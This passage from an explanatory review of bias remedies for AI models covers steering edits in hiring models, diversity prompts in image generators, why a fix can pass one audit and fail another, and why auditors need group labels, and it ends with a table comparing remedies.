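On the four open models, the edit cut the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the résumés were anonymous but mentioned an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or from Georgetown or Emory. The directions came from artificial examples with explicit signs of race and sex, so this is good evidence that the edit also works when the signs are less obvious.

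The side effects differed by model. The table shows the effect on scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and on the share of applicants accepted in realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
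| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias, but this can't explain all of the 13.5-point rise for Gemma 3 12B. Closing a 12-point race gap by raising the lower group to the higher group's rate would lift the average by 6 points, and doing the same for sex would add at most another 6. The edit must therefore also have made the model more lenient in general, and an employer using the edited model would have to reset its standard for an interview.

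Chand and colleagues had much less success with similar edits, which lowered the stereotype score in 35% to 42.5% of runs. Their models were smaller, they measured the probabilities of sentences instead of decisions about people, and they removed the group direction entirely instead of moving it to a midpoint. The last difference may matter most, because Karvonen and Marks found that complete removal left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

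### Asking an image model for diversity

Asking image models for diversity also gives uneven results. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), Raza, Powers and colleagues tested five models on pictures of chief executives, nurses, software engineers, teachers and athletes. For each job, they used a neutral prompt, such as "A CEO in an office", and another that explicitly asked for diversity. Each model generated ten pictures per prompt, and people labelled them.

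The table averages results over the five jobs. The last two columns show how far, on average, the share of women in each job was from 50%.

| Model | Women, neutral | Women, diversity requested | Distance from 50%, neutral | Distance from 50%, diversity requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 64% | 72% | 22 points | 30 points |
| Imagen 4 | 58% | 84% | 32 points | 38 points |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57% | 60% | 31 points | 30 points |
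| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 40% | 78% | 50 points | 36 points |
| Grok 2 | 40% | 82% | 50 points | 48 points |
| Average | 52% | 75% | 37 points | 37 points |

Asking for diversity produced many more women but, on average, did not bring individual jobs closer to equal shares of men and women. Grok 2 went from drawing only men as chief executives and software engineers to drawing only women. Stable Diffusion improved the most, but it still drew only women as nurses and teachers.

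The racial mix changed in the same way. Among the people labelled Asian, Black or White, Stable Diffusion's nurses went from all White to all Black, and its teachers went from all White to all Asian. Imagen's chief executives went from all White to 89% Asian and 11% Black. DALL·E 3's chief executives came closer to an even mix, going from 80% Asian to 40% Asian, 20% Black and 40% White.

With ten pictures per prompt, each percentage can be off by about 30 points, so the results for individual jobs are rough. But a change from no women to all women is far too large to be chance.

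This overcorrection probably happens because a model draws each picture without access to the others. If it treats "diverse" as a request for a woman, it can draw a woman every time. Prompt rewriting avoids this problem by choosing a group at random for each picture, although products usually hide the rewritten prompt from users.

### Why a repair can pass one test and fail another

A remedy can remove the one sign of bias that a test measures and leave others. Chand and colleagues cite 2019 research on word vectors from which programs had removed the direction that separated "he" from "she". Words with the same stereotype, such as those for jobs usually associated with women, still clustered together, but a test that measured only the removed direction would have found no bias.

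A developer can correct how often women appear in generated images without changing what the women are shown doing. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) shows pairs of pictures in which the generators drew the requested sex correctly, but the men did the job while the women posed for the camera. Fair Diffusion, an earlier method for balancing who appears, left the woman posing or idle in every pair. The paper's own method showed men and women in similar roles. All three sets of pictures would have received the same score in an audit that only counted women.

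A repair can also affect biases that it did not target. Chand and colleagues used each of their four methods against one bias at a time, then tested all four kinds: race, religion, sex and profession. They combined stereotyping and language ability in one score:

score = *L* · min(*S*, 100 − *S*) / 50

Here *L* is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a sensible continuation to an irrelevant one, and *S* is the stereotype score. A model with *L* = 90 and *S* = 60 scores 72 overall. A remedy that brings *S* to the ideal 50 but lowers *L* to 70 reduces the overall score to 70, even though it removes the measured bias.

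The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of cases, while scores for the other biases worsened significantly in 31.5% of comparisons. The results for religion are less reliable because they depend on 78 examples. StereoSet also has known flaws, including stereotypes that may not be harmful, so these percentages are poor estimates of the effect on real users. They are still a good reason to test for several biases after trying to reduce one.

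### Why auditors need group labels

An employer that doesn't record applicants' race can't check whether its hiring decisions ignored race, even though leaving race out may seem the safest way to ensure that they do. Suppose 500 White and 500 Black people apply for jobs, and a model selects 200 of the White applicants and 100 of the Black applicants. The selection rates are 40% and 20%, but an employer with no record of race would know only that the model had selected 30% of all applicants.

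Removing names isn't enough to prevent bias, because a model can infer race from an applicant's college, as it did in Karvonen and Marks's test. An employer can keep applicants' race labels in a separate file that the screening model never receives, and use them only to compare results. Without the labels, nobody would know to investigate a difference in selection rates, though such a difference doesn't prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in qualifications.

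Many remedies need labels too. Karvonen and Marks needed examples from each group to find the directions they edited, and Shen and colleagues needed a classifier to count the people in their pictures. Errors in the labels can carry over into the remedy. Shen and colleagues warn that their classifier may marginalise people with unusual facial features, and that their categories leave out people who are non-binary or of mixed race. Labels are also sensitive, so Girrbach and colleagues release theirs for race and sex only on request and under conditions.

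### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Stage | Bias tested | Result | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | Data | CLIP's default to one sex | Smaller default | No known recipe for a chosen share in generated images |
| Reweighting after filtering | Data | Loss of the word "woman" from captions | Within about 1% of the original frequency | Keeps the web's own skew |
| Matched sentences (BiasEdit) | Training | Stereotypes in text | Lower in 72.5% of runs | Can damage language ability |
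| Fine-tuning towards chosen shares | Training | Sex and race in pictures of occupations | Sex gap cut from 67 to 16 points | Weaker on varied prompts; can worsen traits it does not target |
| Preference training on a dialect score | Training | Failure to write in dialect | High automatic score with GRPO | Speakers judged GRPO's text least dialectal |
| Fine-tuning on features speakers approved | Training | Failure to recognise varieties of English | Accuracy up from 38.9% to 58.3% on real text | Does not cover AAE |
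| Steering | Internal edit | Preference for SAE over AAE | AAE chosen 18 to 24 points more often | Only team members judged the text |
| Moving race and sex to a midpoint | Internal edit | Hiring decisions | Gaps below 2.5 points | Can change how many applicants the model accepts |
| Anti-bias instruction | Instructions | Hiring decisions | Gaps near zero in simple prompts | Gaps of up to 12 points with realistic detail |
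| Request for diversity | Instructions | Sex and race in pictures of occupations | More women and fewer White people | Overcorrection; no closer to equal shares of men and women on average |
| Prompt rewriting | Product | Who appears in pictures | Developer can set the shares | Can falsify history and add clichés |
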